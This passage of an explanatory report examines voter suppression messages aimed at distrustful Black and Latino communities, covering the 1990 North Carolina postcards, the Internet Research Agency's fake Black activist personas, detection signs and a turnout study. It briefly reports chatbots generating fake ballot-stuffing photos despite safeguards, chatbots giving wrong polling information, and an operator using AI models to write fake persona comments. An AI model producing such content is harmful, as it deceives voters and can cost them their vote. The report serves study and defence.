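# AI-Generated Voter Suppression Aimed at Distrustful Communities: Recognising It, Measuring It and Responding

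## Messages that keep people from voting, and the distrust they use

A voter suppression message is meant to stop or discourage a particular group of eligible people from voting. Senders have used leaflets, postcards, recorded phone calls and social media posts. They usually choose a group because they expect it to vote for the other side, and they often tailor the wording to that group's experiences with police, courts, immigration officers or political parties. Most of the detailed public evidence comes from the United States, where lawsuits and congressional inquiries have exposed how several such campaigns worked. The kinds of message are probably much the same elsewhere, but the law differs between countries, and so does the distrust, which depends on each community's history.

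### Deception, threats and discouragement

Procedural deception is false information about when, where, how or whether someone may vote. In 2016, for instance, Twitter posts invited Hillary Clinton's supporters to vote by text message, which no state allowed.

Voter intimidation means threatening people with harm, such as arrest or debt collection, for voting. In Campaign Legal Center's *Rattling the Vote Cage*, former Justice Department lawyer Gerry Hebert describes an anonymous 2006 flyer aimed at Black precincts in Dallas, which warned that people who went to the polls could face arrest. In 2020, people made similar threats through robocalls, automated phone calls that play a recorded or synthetic message.

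A discouragement message argues that voting is pointless or that people should boycott the election, without giving false voting rules or making threats. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, spread such arguments around the 2016 US election through accounts posing as Black American activists. Others have made the argument openly and in earnest, including W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black historian and civil rights leader, who explained in *The Nation* in 1956 why he would not vote that year.

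A useful way to sort new messages is by what would counter them. If a message gives a false date, the county election office can publish the right one. If a message makes voters fear arrest, they need a believable assurance, from someone with the standing to give it, that nobody will arrest them. A boycott argument may contain nothing to correct, but opponents can argue against it or, if the sender has faked an identity, expose the fake.

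American law makes roughly the same distinctions. Threats are the clearest case, because Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act forbids anyone, private or official, to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters, or to attempt it. Even so, the FBI declined to investigate the Dallas flyer, according to Hebert.

Legal sources disagree on whether Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act covers false claims about voting rules. The Justice Department's *Voting Rights Fact Sheet* (2024) lists knowingly false information about the time, place or manner of voting among the things that may violate the section. The Public Interest Legal Foundation (2021), a conservative legal group, described it more narrowly, as a ban on directly intimidating, threatening or coercing a voter before or during voting. The group was arguing about state election audits, but its reading would exclude many false claims about voting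 rules.

The First Amendment protects most arguments for not voting as political speech. A foreign agency that spreads them under false names may break laws on fraud or foreign agents, but a citizen who publishes the same words under a real name does not.

### The North Carolina postcards of 1990

Real messages do not always fit one kind. In the autumn of 1990 Jesse Helms, a Republican senator from North Carolina, was defending his seat against Harvey Gantt, a Black former mayor of Charlotte. In mid-October new figures showed that Black voter registration had grown by 10.6% since April, twice the white rate, and a newspaper poll put Gantt eight points ahead. According to the complaint in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. North Carolina Republican Party* (1992), the Helms campaign and the state party then hired a consultant to run what they called a "ballot security" programme,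 supposedly to deter fraud.

On October 26 and 29 the programme mailed at least 81,000 postcards to households with a registered Democrat in at least 86 precincts. About 94% of the registered voters in those precincts were Black. On October 29 it mailed at least 44,000 more, all to Black voters. For this second mailing the organisers had data on more than 260,000 registered voters who seemed to have changed address. Over 220,000 of these voters were white, and the organisers sent none of them a card.

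The card was headed "Voter Registration Bulletin". It falsely stated that people could vote only if they had lived in the precinct for the previous 30 days, and that poll workers would ask each voter about this. People who had moved within their county could still vote, as could people who had moved anywhere in the state during the last 30 days. At least 22,000 of the Black voters marked as movers in the data had stayed in the same county. The card ended by warning that lying to an election official about one's residence was a federal crime punishable by up to five years in jail.

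The Department did not dispute that such a crime exists. The warning was threatening because it came right after the statement that an official would ask voters how long they had lived at their address. A voter who had moved across town in August now saw a prison term attached to the answer. The card therefore combined procedural deception with intimidation, and the Department sued under the laws against intimidation, alleging that the organisers had included the false rule to confuse voters and the criminal penalty to frighten them. It also alleged separately that the organisers meant to intimidate, that the card did intimidate, and that it had a reasonable tendency to do so. The third allegation mattered because, as Hebert explains, the Department had concluded that it did not need to prove intent under Section 11(b).

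These claims never went to trial. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *U.S.A. v. NC Republican Party* shows a complaint filed on February 26, 1992 and a consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order, signed the next day. The judgment ran until December 1996. Carter Wrenn, a Republican consultant, said at the time that the Helms campaign signed only to avoid the cost of litigation, but he later told INDY Week, "It was my screwup."

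Officials and opponents responded to the cards before election day. The Carolina Times (1990), a Black newspaper in Durham, reported on November 3 that state Democrats had called the claim "an outright lie", and state and county election officials issued corrections. According to the Department, while those corrections were going out, people working on the programme tried to remail a batch of cards that a computer error had misaddressed. Hebert credits the FBI investigation and the press coverage with limiting the damage, but recalls that some recipients still feared arrest and gives no count of how many stayed home.

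In its complaint about the card, the Department argued that the lasting effects of past discrimination could make practices meant to discourage Black voters more harmful. On that view, the same threat can affect people differently depending on their history.

### Distrust with a history

Group-specific distrust is distrust of institutions that is common in a community because of its own history with them. It needs to be distinguished from general distrust, which is widespread. Gallup (2026) found that only 17% of Americans had high confidence in the criminal justice system.

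In June 2025, 24% of Black adults and 52% of white adults expressed confidence in the police, the widest racial gap for any institution in Gallup's *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low*. Black adults' confidence was 19% in 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd, and 27% in 2021, and it has stayed low under presidents of both parties. Partisan distrust, by contrast, can change quickly when the presidency changes hands. Democrats' confidence in the presidency fell by 58 points in the year after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden.

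Pollsters get different answers when they ask about local police. Law Officer's *Confidence in Police Surge According to Gallup* reports that 64% of Black adults and 77% of white adults in Gallup's 2024 polling had confidence in their local police. An election office that needs someone to rebut a false threat of arrest might therefore consider a local officer whom residents know, since they may believe that officer even if they would not believe "the police" in general.

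Pew Research Center (2024) asked Black adults whether various institutions were "designed to hold Black people back". Some 70% answered a great deal or a fair amount for the courts, 74% for prisons and 68% for policing. The figure for the political system was 67%, as reposted in NAPCO's *Most Black Americans believe U.S. institutions were designed to hold Black people* (2024). Pew presented these beliefs alongside events that help to explain them, going back to slavery. Some of the reasons are current, as Black people made up 12% of the population but 32% of sentenced state and federal prisoners in 2022, according to Los Angeles Times' *A majority of Black Americans believe U.S. institutions are conspiring against them* (2024). That disparity does not prove intent, but it is understandable that people who live with it might suspect it.

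Views of elections are harder to interpret because pollsters have asked different questions. In July 2026, Pew Research Center's *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections’ fairness and accuracy?* (2026) drew on a survey of 3,554 adults. Loffman (2026), in *Americans are increasingly worried about voting, new poll shows*, reported a March PBS News/NPR/Marist poll of 1,591 adults. Kousser, Prather and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in American Elections Has Declined Since 2024*, surveyed 11,406 eligible voters around the turn of the year and asked about the polling place as well as the vote count.

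| Share who were | Black | Latino | Asian American | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident the midterms would be fair and accurate (Pew Research Center) | 50% | 54% | 62% | 57% |
| Confident their state or local government would run a fair election (Loffman) | 63% | 57% | – | 72% |
| Confident of an accurate national vote count (Kousser and colleagues) | 62% | 60% | 62% | 61% |
| Concerned about intimidation at the polls (Kousser and colleagues) | 46% | 46% | – | 10% |
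| Worried that immigration officers might question them at the polls, despite being citizens (Kousser and colleagues) | 21% | 31% | 31% | 8% |

The gaps between groups on whether elections are fair are modest and change with the wording of the question. There is no gap in confidence in the vote count, mainly because white respondents' confidence fell from 80% to 61% in a year. In the last two rows, however, Black and Latino respondents were more than four times as likely as white respondents to be concerned about intimidation. The groups therefore differ far more over what may happen to them when they go to vote than over whether their votes will count, and threatening messages are designed to exploit the worry about intimidation.

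For Latino citizens, much of the worry concerns immigration enforcement. Axios' *California's Latino voters voice rising fears over immigration* (October 2025) reported a survey in which 66% of the state's Latino voters worried about federal officials monitoring polling places. In a UnidosUS poll that month, reported by CBS News, 41% of respondents feared that immigration agents might arrest them or someone close to them despite legal status. They had grounds for this fear, because the Supreme Court had frozen an order that stopped agents in southern California from detaining people solely on factors such as apparent ethnicity or speaking Spanish. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, had also suggested placing immigration agents at the polls, though a Homeland Security official later promised that there would be none, as Loffman notes.

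This distrust also has an older basis. In New Jersey in 1981, officers with two-way radios and firearms stood at polling places in minority precincts, wearing armbands marked "National Ballot Security Task Force". *DNC v. RNC* (2009), a federal court opinion on the settlement the Republican National Committee signed after Democrats sued, is the source for that account. PFAW and NAACP, two civil rights organisations, describe similar programmes in Louisiana, Georgia, Missouri and other states later in the decade. National party documents contain a prediction that the Louisiana programme would remove at least 60,000 people from the rolls.

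Given that record, a Black or Latino voter who takes a false warning about police at the polls seriously is drawing a fair inference. Fear does not necessarily keep people from voting, however. UnidosUS, the Latino civil rights organisation behind the October 2025 poll, also found Latino voters planning to turn out in numbers close to the 2018 midterm record. Communities also organise their own defence. Before the 2026 midterms, Onyx Impact, a nonprofit that studies disinformation aimed at Black Americans, released a playbook to help journalists and organisations counter it (Johnson, 2026, *Onyx Impact Releases a Propaganda Playbook to Combat Disinformation*).

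### Hidden senders and generated content

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. It may use deception, threats, arguments for a boycott or true statements. Such operations often use impersonated personas, which are fake accounts or organisations presented as belonging to the community they address. The North Carolina programme was a domestic campaign with a known sponsor, but it somewhat resembled an influence operation because the organisers deliberately left the line naming the party as payer off the 44,000 cards that went only to Black voters. Those mailings were also an early form of microtargeting, which means using data on individuals or small groups to choose who sees a message.

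Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It can write many versions of a message, create a fake photo of something that never happened, or make a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that sounds like a real person. Before the midterms, researchers tested whether AI companies' safeguards would stop this sort of use. Several chatbots produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to Toluse Olorunnipa of *The Atlantic*, quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). Someone trying to lower turnout would most likely use such a picture, which contains no voting rule or threat, to support a claim that the election is rigged and voting is pointless.

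Campaigns now use chatbots to talk with voters. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that voters may receive false information, or promises that the campaign does not endorse. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, warned in October that chatbots can give the wrong polling place, deadline or voting requirement (*New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing*, 2026). An unintended error is not voter suppression as defined here, and it falls outside the "knowingly false" information that the Justice Department had in mind in 2024, but a voter who misses the deadline because of it still loses the vote. An election office that hears of a wrong polling place being shared therefore has to correct it at once, before finding out whether a person planted it or a chatbot got it wrong.

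## Recognising accounts that pose as members of a community

People who distrust election officials or the police may still trust others in their own community, and an outsider can exploit this by posing as one of them. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) did so on a large scale from 2015 to 2017, when its staff in St Petersburg posed as Black activists. Their calls to boycott the 2016 election came mainly in the last weeks before the vote.

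Investigators have documented the company's activity unusually fully. In February 2018 Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference, charged the company and 13 Russians in an indictment reproduced in the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry*. The Senate Intelligence Committee obtained data on the accounts from Facebook, Twitter and Google and gave it to two outside teams, which published their findings in December 2018. DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues wrote *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* for New Knowledge, a security company. Howard, Ganesh and colleagues wrote *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018* for Oxford University and the analytics firm Graphika. The committee's own report, *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, followed in October 2019 and draws on both studies.

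All the figures on posts and followers depend on the platforms' own lists of IRA accounts. DiResta and colleagues point out that the platforms did not explain how they compiled those lists. The platforms also left out users' comments, so the researchers could count how many people responded to a post but could not read what they said.

### Staff and budget

Prosecutors alleged that the IRA employed hundreds of people, including writers, graphic designers, data analysts and search-engine specialists. By April 2014 it had set up a department for the United States, sometimes called the "translator project", and by July 2016 more than 80 people worked there. Two employees toured nine states in June 2014 to gather intelligence. Others studied American political groups online, recording their size, how often they posted and how readers responded.

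By September 2016 the monthly budget exceeded 73 million roubles, or about $1.25 million. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared this with the roughly $100,000 that the IRA spent on Facebook advertising over two years, to show how small a part ads played. The comparison is loose because, according to the indictment, the $1.25 million paid for all of "Project Lakhta", which also targeted people in Russia and other countries. Prosecutors gave only the total, so the cost of the Black personas is unknown.

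### Building an audience

The operators started posting on Facebook and Instagram in January 2015, nearly two years before the election. Most of their posts for Black audiences could have come from a genuine page. They covered Black history, praised Black beauty, supported Black-owned businesses and shared news of police killings. The grievances were real, and many of the stories were true.

Of the 81 Facebook pages in the data, DiResta and colleagues classed 30 as aimed at Black audiences. Those pages had 1,187,810 followers, a total that counts people once for each page they followed. The 25 pages aimed at the right had 1,446,588 followers, and the seven aimed at the left had 689,045. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the IRA targeted no group of Americans more than African Americans. "Blacktivist", one of the most successful pages, drew 11.2 million engagements (likes, shares,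 comments and other reactions). On Instagram, five of the IRA's ten largest accounts addressed Black audiences, and the biggest had more than 300,000 followers. Of the IRA's 1,107 YouTube videos, 1,063 dealt with Black Lives Matter and police brutality.

Most of the pages, however, drew little engagement. Howard and colleagues found that 20 of the 81 pages received 99% of the total. Only two of the pages for Black audiences were among the IRA's ten most successful on Facebook.

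A medium-sized effort like the "Black Matters" brand took a lot of work. The operators launched its Facebook page in June 2015 and a website the following February. They added a podcast, 95 YouTube videos, Facebook stickers and accounts on Instagram, Twitter, Tumblr and Google+. Facebook took the original page down in 2016, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The page stopped posting on August 19, and four days later the operators were running one at a new address with a new logo.

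The 30 pages also promoted one another, which was much rarer among the Facebook pages aimed at the left and the right. A person who followed one would soon see material from others, mixed with posts from genuine Black media. DiResta and colleagues call this pattern a "media mirage". For example, the operators published a true story about a young Black inventor on page after page, with small changes of tone. Readers saw the same view in many places and could reasonably assume that many people held it.

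Russian agencies used this kind of impersonation before social media. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent forged Ku Klux Klan letters to African and Asian Olympic committees before the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics. The KGB also sent 60 Black organisations invented accounts of atrocities by a Jewish group.

### Buying ads by interest

The operators advertised mainly to bring people to the pages. Facebook let advertisers select people by "interests", categories such as "Veterans" or "Malcolm X". More than 66% of the IRA's Facebook ads contained a term related to race, but that includes ads shown to conservatives. Howard and colleagues give a better idea of the intended audience. They sorted 2,855 ads into segments by the interests chosen, and two segments, "African American Politics and Culture" and "Black Identity and Nationalism", were plainly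 Black. The table combines these two segments, with the cost per click calculated from their totals.

| Audience segment | Ads | Spending (roubles) | Clicks | Roubles per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black audiences (two segments) | 1,087 | 1,350,489 | 1,563,584 | 0.86 |
| Conservative politics and culture | 166 | 1,025,843 | 254,007 | 4.04 |
| Latin American culture | 143 | 120,328 | 548,139 | 0.22 |
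| All segments | 2,855 | 4,911,680 | 3,136,946 | 1.57 |

Black audiences received 38% of the Internet Research Agency (IRA) ads and accounted for half the clicks, at a cost of about $20,000. Facebook sells ad space by auction, and reaching Black and Latino users cost less because there was less demand from other advertisers. Clicking an ad only took someone to an IRA page, and many who clicked did not follow the page. "Brown Power", aimed at Latinos, got 694,633 clicks from its ads but had 204,331 followers.

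Hardly any of this advertising concerned the vote. Only 77 of the 1,519 ads that people saw before the election named Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, and more than half of all ad views came after the election. Howard and colleagues counted 1,673 instances in which an ad was limited to a location, 543 of them in swing states, and judged that race mattered more than a state's electoral weight in the choice of places. The operators chose cities with large Black communities or recent protests over police violence, such as Ferguson, Baltimore and Oakland.

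It is unclear how precise the selection was. Facebook told the Senate that the IRA had not used its tool for uploading contact lists, and the committee took this as a sign of limited sophistication. But DiResta and colleagues found three "custom audiences" named in the data for 31 ads, as well as audiences that Facebook built to resemble the followers of three IRA pages. Both accounts may be true, since an advertiser can build a custom audience without a contact list, for instance from people who have responded to a page. Either way, the IRA appears to have known less about individuals than the organisers of the 1990 North Carolina postcards, who worked from voter records.

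### From grievance to boycott

Prosecutors said the effort to keep minority voters at home, or persuade them to vote for a third-party candidate, began in the second half of 2016. Mother Jones' *Russians Tried to Suppress Minority Turnout, Spread Lies About Voter Fraud* (2018) quotes a passage in which prosecutors cite an October 16 Instagram post from an account called "Woke Blacks". The Russian operators argued in the post that hatred of Trump was misleading Black people into supporting Clinton and that they would do better not to vote at all. According to Good Morning America, less than a week before election day the operators bought Instagram ads for Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate, under the name Blacktivist.

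DiResta and colleagues examined the period from November 5 to 9 day by day. On November 5 the Black personas discussed a university protest and a police photograph, and only about five of their Instagram posts were political. On November 6 "Woke Blacks" recommended voting for Stein or boycotting the election. The next day the operators circulated a video, attributed to two invented Black commentators, about why Black people should not vote. On election day they kept posting about Black beauty and unity on Facebook, but they repeatedly brought up a boycott on Instagram, including on their largest account.

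Researchers differ on what counts as voter suppression. Young Mie Kim, an expert on digital advertising whose work the Senate Intelligence Committee cites, included boycott calls, promotion of a third candidate and attacks on Clinton. She found no comparable effort aimed at the right. Under the definitions used here, only the boycott calls are discouragement messages, because an ad for Stein encourages voting and an attack on Clinton is ordinary campaigning apart from the sender's false identity. Counting all three together would overstate how many posts urged people to stay home, even if the operators had one aim throughout.

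The IRA also deceived people about voting procedures, though the clearest examples came from accounts that did not pose as Black activists. One account told people who had voted for Bernie Sanders in the primaries that officials would not let them vote for Clinton. Another, posing as a liberal gay man, posted links for "voting online" dozens of times, apparently with little response. Howard and colleagues say that the IRA steered African American voters towards wrong procedures too.

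### How much of it was suppression

The boycott posts were a small part of the output. DiResta and colleagues found 1,777 Facebook posts that mentioned Clinton, all negative. Only 268 appeared on pages for Black or left-leaning audiences. Those posts drew 49,635 engagements, while the rest drew 1.7 million. One of the plainest "don't vote" posts, on an Instagram account with about 150,000 followers, drew 453 engagements.

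After describing boycott campaigns and the repetitive slogans they relied on, Howard and colleagues write that "this" makes up most of the content aimed at African Americans. It is unclear whether "this" refers to the boycott or the slogans, but a few paragraphs later they say that most content for African American voters consisted of slogans about identity, which agrees with the other study.

The proportion is still a poor guide to the operators' purpose. IRA managers expected ordinary material to make a persona believable. One former employee described a quota of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments per shift. John Kelly, the head of Graphika, told the Senate that a propagandist publishes mostly true things so that people will take the false one seriously when it comes. Counting posts therefore shows how the operators spent their time, but not how much they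 hoped to gain from the few that mattered. Research on turnout would be needed to show whether those few posts kept anyone from voting.

After the election the operators turned the Black personas against Trump, promoted protests, and posted more on Facebook and Instagram. They also expanded into other communities. Howard and colleagues found little content aimed at Mexican Americans before the vote, but afterwards Brown Power grew on the same themes of discrimination and distrust of government.

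### The real people involved

The operators took the names of existing organisations, including Cop Block and Black Guns Matter. DiResta and colleagues suggest they did this to reassure anyone who searched for the name, or to benefit from its reputation. Their most popular Instagram post, with 254,179 likes, reused an advertisement from a Black-owned leather goods company. The operators also deceived well-known organisations. Color of Change, a civil rights group, shared Black Matters articles with its followers.

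The IRA also dealt with people directly. It advertised for writers, designers, photographers and speakers, most often on its pages for Black audiences. The Senate Intelligence Committee describes a Black activist who received about $700 for teaching 12 self-defence classes in a park under the name "BlackFist". In Cleveland, the operators asked Black-led businesses for personal information in exchange for free promotion. The Russian news outlet RBC estimated that the IRA spent about $80,000 supporting 100 American activists, who organised some 40 protests.

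The activists, classes and protests were real, and only the sponsor was fake. DiResta and colleagues could not establish whether the platforms or investigators had contacted the people who responded to the recruitment posts, so it is unclear whether anyone told the activists afterwards that the sponsor was fake.

### What gave the accounts away

Facebook announced in September 2017 that it had found about 3,000 ads connected to some 470 fake accounts and pages, which it later attributed to the IRA. Almost all the ads were paid for in roubles. Facebook used the ads to find the much larger body of unpaid posts by the same accounts.

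The strongest evidence was in records that only the companies held. The operators registered most of their Twitter accounts through proxy servers that hid their location, but registered a significant number from a single internet address in Venezuela or from the IRA's own building. The device information for some accounts included a Russian mobile carrier. Howard and colleagues found that teams posing as liberals and teams posing as conservatives had worked from the same address. Google's records linked one email address to both the channel of the two invented Black commentators and the IRA's "Cop Block US" channel.

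Outsiders could have noticed fewer signs. On November 5, 2016, the most successful post by a Black persona on Twitter copied a Los Angeles television station's headline word for word. DiResta and colleagues often saw such copying and think it helped to hide weak English. Some accounts also changed identity. One posted local news from Jackson, Mississippi for a year, fell silent in May 2016, and returned the day after the election as a page for Black gun owners. Eight months later it reappeared with an image of a Guy Fawkes mask. But the press did not publicly suspect Black Matters until October 2017, more than two years after its launch.

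### Ghana in 2020 and STOIC in 2024

DiResta and colleagues predicted in 2018 that as platforms made fake accounts harder to run, operators would rely more on recruiting real people, which would be extremely difficult to detect. In March 2020, Facebook removed a network that fitted this prediction, made up of 49 accounts, 69 pages and 85 Instagram accounts. People in Ghana and Nigeria had run it on behalf of individuals in Russia whom Facebook linked to past IRA activity. The Ghanaian staff worked for what appeared to be a human rights charity, and some seem not to have known who was behind it.

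They posted about racism, police violence and Black pride, much as the St Petersburg staff had done in 2015. Facebook said they were still building an audience. Public reports on the network do not describe calls to stay home or the use of generative AI. The lack of reported calls to stay home is weak evidence about the sponsors' plans, because in 2016 the boycott messages came only in the autumn.

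In May 2024 Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts and attributed the network to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. The personas included Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens. The operators used them to comment under posts by news organisations and politicians, mostly in support of Israel's war in Gaza. Some genuine users replied that the comments were propaganda. Meta thought AI had probably written many of them. OpenAI banned accounts connected to the firm at about the same time, and said the operators had used its models to write articles and comments and to invent biographies for their personas.

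The STOIC network's known posts for American readers were about the war and did not urge anyone to stay away from the polls. Of the three operations, the IRA's told people not to vote but did not use generative AI, STOIC's used AI for another purpose, and the Ghanaian one is not known to have used AI or told people not to vote.

### Signs a reviewer can use

A reviewer usually starts with one account and no access to the platform's records. The table lists signs from the IRA case and reasons a genuine activist might also show them.

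| Sign | What the IRA's operators did | Innocent explanation | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account used to have another name or subject | Turned a local news account into a page for Black gun owners | People rename, sell or hand over accounts | Anyone, if an archive copy exists |
| Text or images match other sources | Copied headlines and put their own logo on memes | Most people repost | Anyone, by searching |
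| A cluster of pages promotes one another | Linked the 30 pages for Black audiences | Allied groups do this | Anyone |
| Nobody local knows the people behind it | Borrowed the names of real groups | Activists may hide their names for fear of harassment or police attention | Community groups, journalists |
| A stranger offers money or asks for personal details | Paid for classes and protests, collected business owners' data | Campaigns recruit, sell T-shirts and collect addresses | The people contacted |
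| Little about elections, then a boycott call just before one | Did this in autumn 2016 | Sincere abstainers also speak up when a vote is near | Anyone |
| The same login address or email serves accounts with opposite politics | Ran "left" and "right" teams from one address | Occasionally an agency or a shared network | The platform |
| Payment or device data conflict with the claimed location | Paid in roubles, used a Russian carrier | Travellers and people with family abroad | The platform, investigators |

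Nobody seems to have measured how often genuine activists show these signs. The limited evidence suggests that the publicly visible signs are common among them. DiResta and colleagues observe that the IRA's memes were largely identical to those that real people shared, and many of the accounts in their map of the "mirage" belonged to real Black media. Even with access to its own records, Twitter apparently misidentified a couple of real users' accounts as Russian when it gave them to the Senate.

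A sign that is rare on genuine pages can be more useful than one that is common on fakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 pages discuss Black politics and 30 of them are fake. A sign that appears on 90% of the fakes and 10% of the genuine pages would pick out 27 fakes and 997 genuine pages, so a page with the sign would have less than a 3% chance of being fake. A sign that appears on only half of the fakes but on one genuine page in 10,000, as a login address shared with political opponents might, would pick out 15 fakes and about one genuine page.

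Combining several weak signs helps less than one might expect, because they tend to occur together in honest cases. For example, a small collective whose members hide their names for safety is also likely to repost other people's memes and promote its friends' pages. A reviewer who has only public signs therefore has grounds to ask questions, but not to accuse anyone. The most useful questions are probably about offline facts: whether an established local group has met these people, whether the organisation whose name they use recognises them, and who paid for the event. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the platform can check logins and payments.

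Wrongly exposing a genuine activist as a fake gives a community that already distrusts institutions another reason to do so. The Senate Intelligence Committee cites a French government report warning that one aim of an influence operation can be to provoke a heavy-handed official response. An election office can avoid part of this risk by correcting false claims about voting rules without accusing anyone, and leaving the question of who runs the account to people with the records to answer it.

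## Judging whether such messages lower turnout

A person who saw a boycott post in 2016 and stayed home might have stayed home anyway. To judge whether a message lowered turnout, researchers have to estimate how many of the people who saw it would have voted without it. They base this estimate on similar people who did not see it. If researchers choose at random who sees the message, the two groups should be alike apart from the message, but if an advertiser chooses, the groups may have differed from the start.

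Nobody appears to have run a randomised experiment with real suppression messages, which would mean trying to stop people from voting. The most direct evidence comes from an observational study of Facebook ads in 2016, which found a small drop in turnout overall and a very large one among some nonwhite voters. Researchers who studied Russian Twitter accounts, or ran experiments with ordinary political ads, have mostly found effects close to zero. Researchers disagree partly about how much weight to give the average effect across everyone studied, since it can hide larger effects in subgroups.

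### Recording ads and matching them to votes

Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, recorded the ads that a sample of Americans saw in the last six weeks of the 2016 campaign and then checked who had voted. About 13,500 people recruited by the survey firm GfK installed a tool called EScope, which worked like an ad blocker but copied ads instead of blocking them. It also recorded the time, the page each ad linked to and an anonymous user code. Of these participants, 10,441 also completed a survey about their background, party and preferred candidate. The participants resembled the voting-age population in race, education, income and region.

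To find suppression ads, the team searched the Facebook ads for terms common in known Russian material and had people check the results. This produced 59,771 ads of four types: ads calling for an election boycott, deceptive ads, ads promoting third-party candidates, and ads attacking a candidate that were shown to that candidate's own side. The team estimated that it had identified 93% of the ads correctly. The sponsors had not reported any campaign activity to the Federal Election Commission or the tax authorities. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was one of these sponsors, and the main estimates cover all of them together.

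TargetSmart, a company that compiles voter records, then looked for the participants in state voter files. It counted a match only if all the personal details agreed exactly. A person missing from the list of voters may not have voted, or the match may have failed, so the team used a statistical model to fill in the uncertain cases. Turnout in the sample was close to the national figure of 65%.

Barncard reports in *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities* that nonwhite participants in battleground states, where the margin was under five points, received four times as many of the ads as their white neighbours. The gap was widest for nonwhite people in those states' "minority counties", where most residents are not white. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for income, education and party, and they found no such pattern in other political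 ads.

### The estimated drop in turnout

People who saw the ads differed from people who did not in race, location and many other ways, so the researchers could not simply compare the two groups. They used entropy balancing, which gives each person in the unexposed group a weight. If the exposed group has a larger share of young people, for example, each young person in the unexposed group counts for more. The researchers chose weights that made the groups match on 35 characteristics, including race, income, education, ideology, party, candidate preference and past voting.

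After weighting, turnout was 65.89% among people who had seen at least one suppression ad and 67.75% among people who had seen none, a difference of 1.86 percentage points. Kim and colleagues call the effect small and urge caution in interpreting it. Their reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.2 points. When they compared only people who were identical on all 35 characteristics, the gap was 5.7 points, but that method discards everyone without an exact match.

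The gaps were much larger in the groups that received the most ads.

| Group | Turnout gap between people who saw the ads and people who did not (points) |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.86 |
| Voters in battleground states | 5.8 |
| Nonwhite voters in battleground states | 7.5 |
| Nonwhite voters in minority counties | 15 |
| Nonwhite voters in minority counties of battleground states | 17.3 |

News coverage has often used another figure, 14.2 points. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Did Racially-Targeted Ads Decrease 2016 Election Turnout?* (2026), for example, correctly reported it as the gap between nonwhite voters in those counties who saw the ads and white voters elsewhere who did not. Because the two groups also differ in race, county and state, the figure is weak evidence of what the ads did. The 17.3-point gap is the relevant one because it is between people in the same group.

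### Whether the ads caused the drop

People choose which accounts to follow, so those who follow a Russian account may already differ from other users. Kim and colleagues argue that their design avoids this common problem because people don't choose which ads they see. The ads also came before the vote, and the researchers used official records instead of asking people whether they had voted, which many misreport.

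But advertisers do choose whom to target, and their choice can create the same problem. Young Mie Kim, the lead author, told Wisconsin Public Radio that it was easier to target Democrats who disliked their party's candidate or had "a general sense of distrust in politics". Such people were probably already less likely to vote. If the advertisers found them, turnout would be lower among people who saw the ads even if the ads had no effect. Weighting removes this difference only to the extent that the 35 characteristics capture it. Candidate preference and past voting probably capture much of it, but the paper's examples of these characteristics don't include trust in government.

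They ran several tests for hidden differences. In one, they calculated how strongly an unmeasured trait would have to affect both ad exposure and voting to explain the result, and concluded that such a trait was unlikely. In another, they checked whether the 2016 ads appeared to reduce turnout in 2012, which could happen only if the groups already differed. The result passed, but the test is informative only if the team left 2012 turnout out of the weighting. Past voting is one of the 35 characteristics, and groups weighted to match on 2012 turnout would pass automatically.

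The choice of comparison group is a more serious problem. The 1.86-point gap is significant when people who saw suppression ads are compared with everyone who did not. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Kim and colleagues also split the comparison group into people who saw only other political ads and people who saw no political ads at all. Turnout among people who saw suppression ads did not differ significantly from turnout in either group, though it was lower than among people who saw only other political ads.

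Their reply is that ordinary political ads went with higher turnout, so suppression ads must work differently. That is possible, and a smaller comparison group makes any real difference harder to detect. But the same pattern could arise if the suppression ads did nothing. Campaigns aim much of their advertising at likely voters, who would raise average turnout among people who saw ordinary political ads and make everyone else's look low. The study's closest test of whether suppression ads lower turnout is the comparison with people who saw no political ads, and it does not show that they do.

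The result is also hard to interpret because two of the four types, third-party promotion and attacks on candidates, are not suppression messages as defined here. Truthout's *Voter Suppression Has Gone Digital* reports that Kim used narrower categories (deception, calls to boycott and threats) in an earlier study of the 2018 election. Barncard notes that boycott ads were the most common type in 2016, but the main estimate pools all four types, so it does not show how much the boycott ads contributed.

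The study also leaves out unpaid posts, such as the IRA's boycott calls on Instagram. Some participants in the unexposed group may have seen those posts, which would make the measured gap smaller than the true one. Failed matches could instead make the gap look larger. For instance, if people who saw the ads moved house more often, they would be harder to match exactly, and more of them might look like nonvoters unless the statistical model fully corrected for this.

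### The 17-point gap

The largest estimates come from the smallest groups. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that wide confidence intervals for some subgroups indicate low precision, but they consider the estimates robust and report similar patterns in a separate analysis that split the sample.

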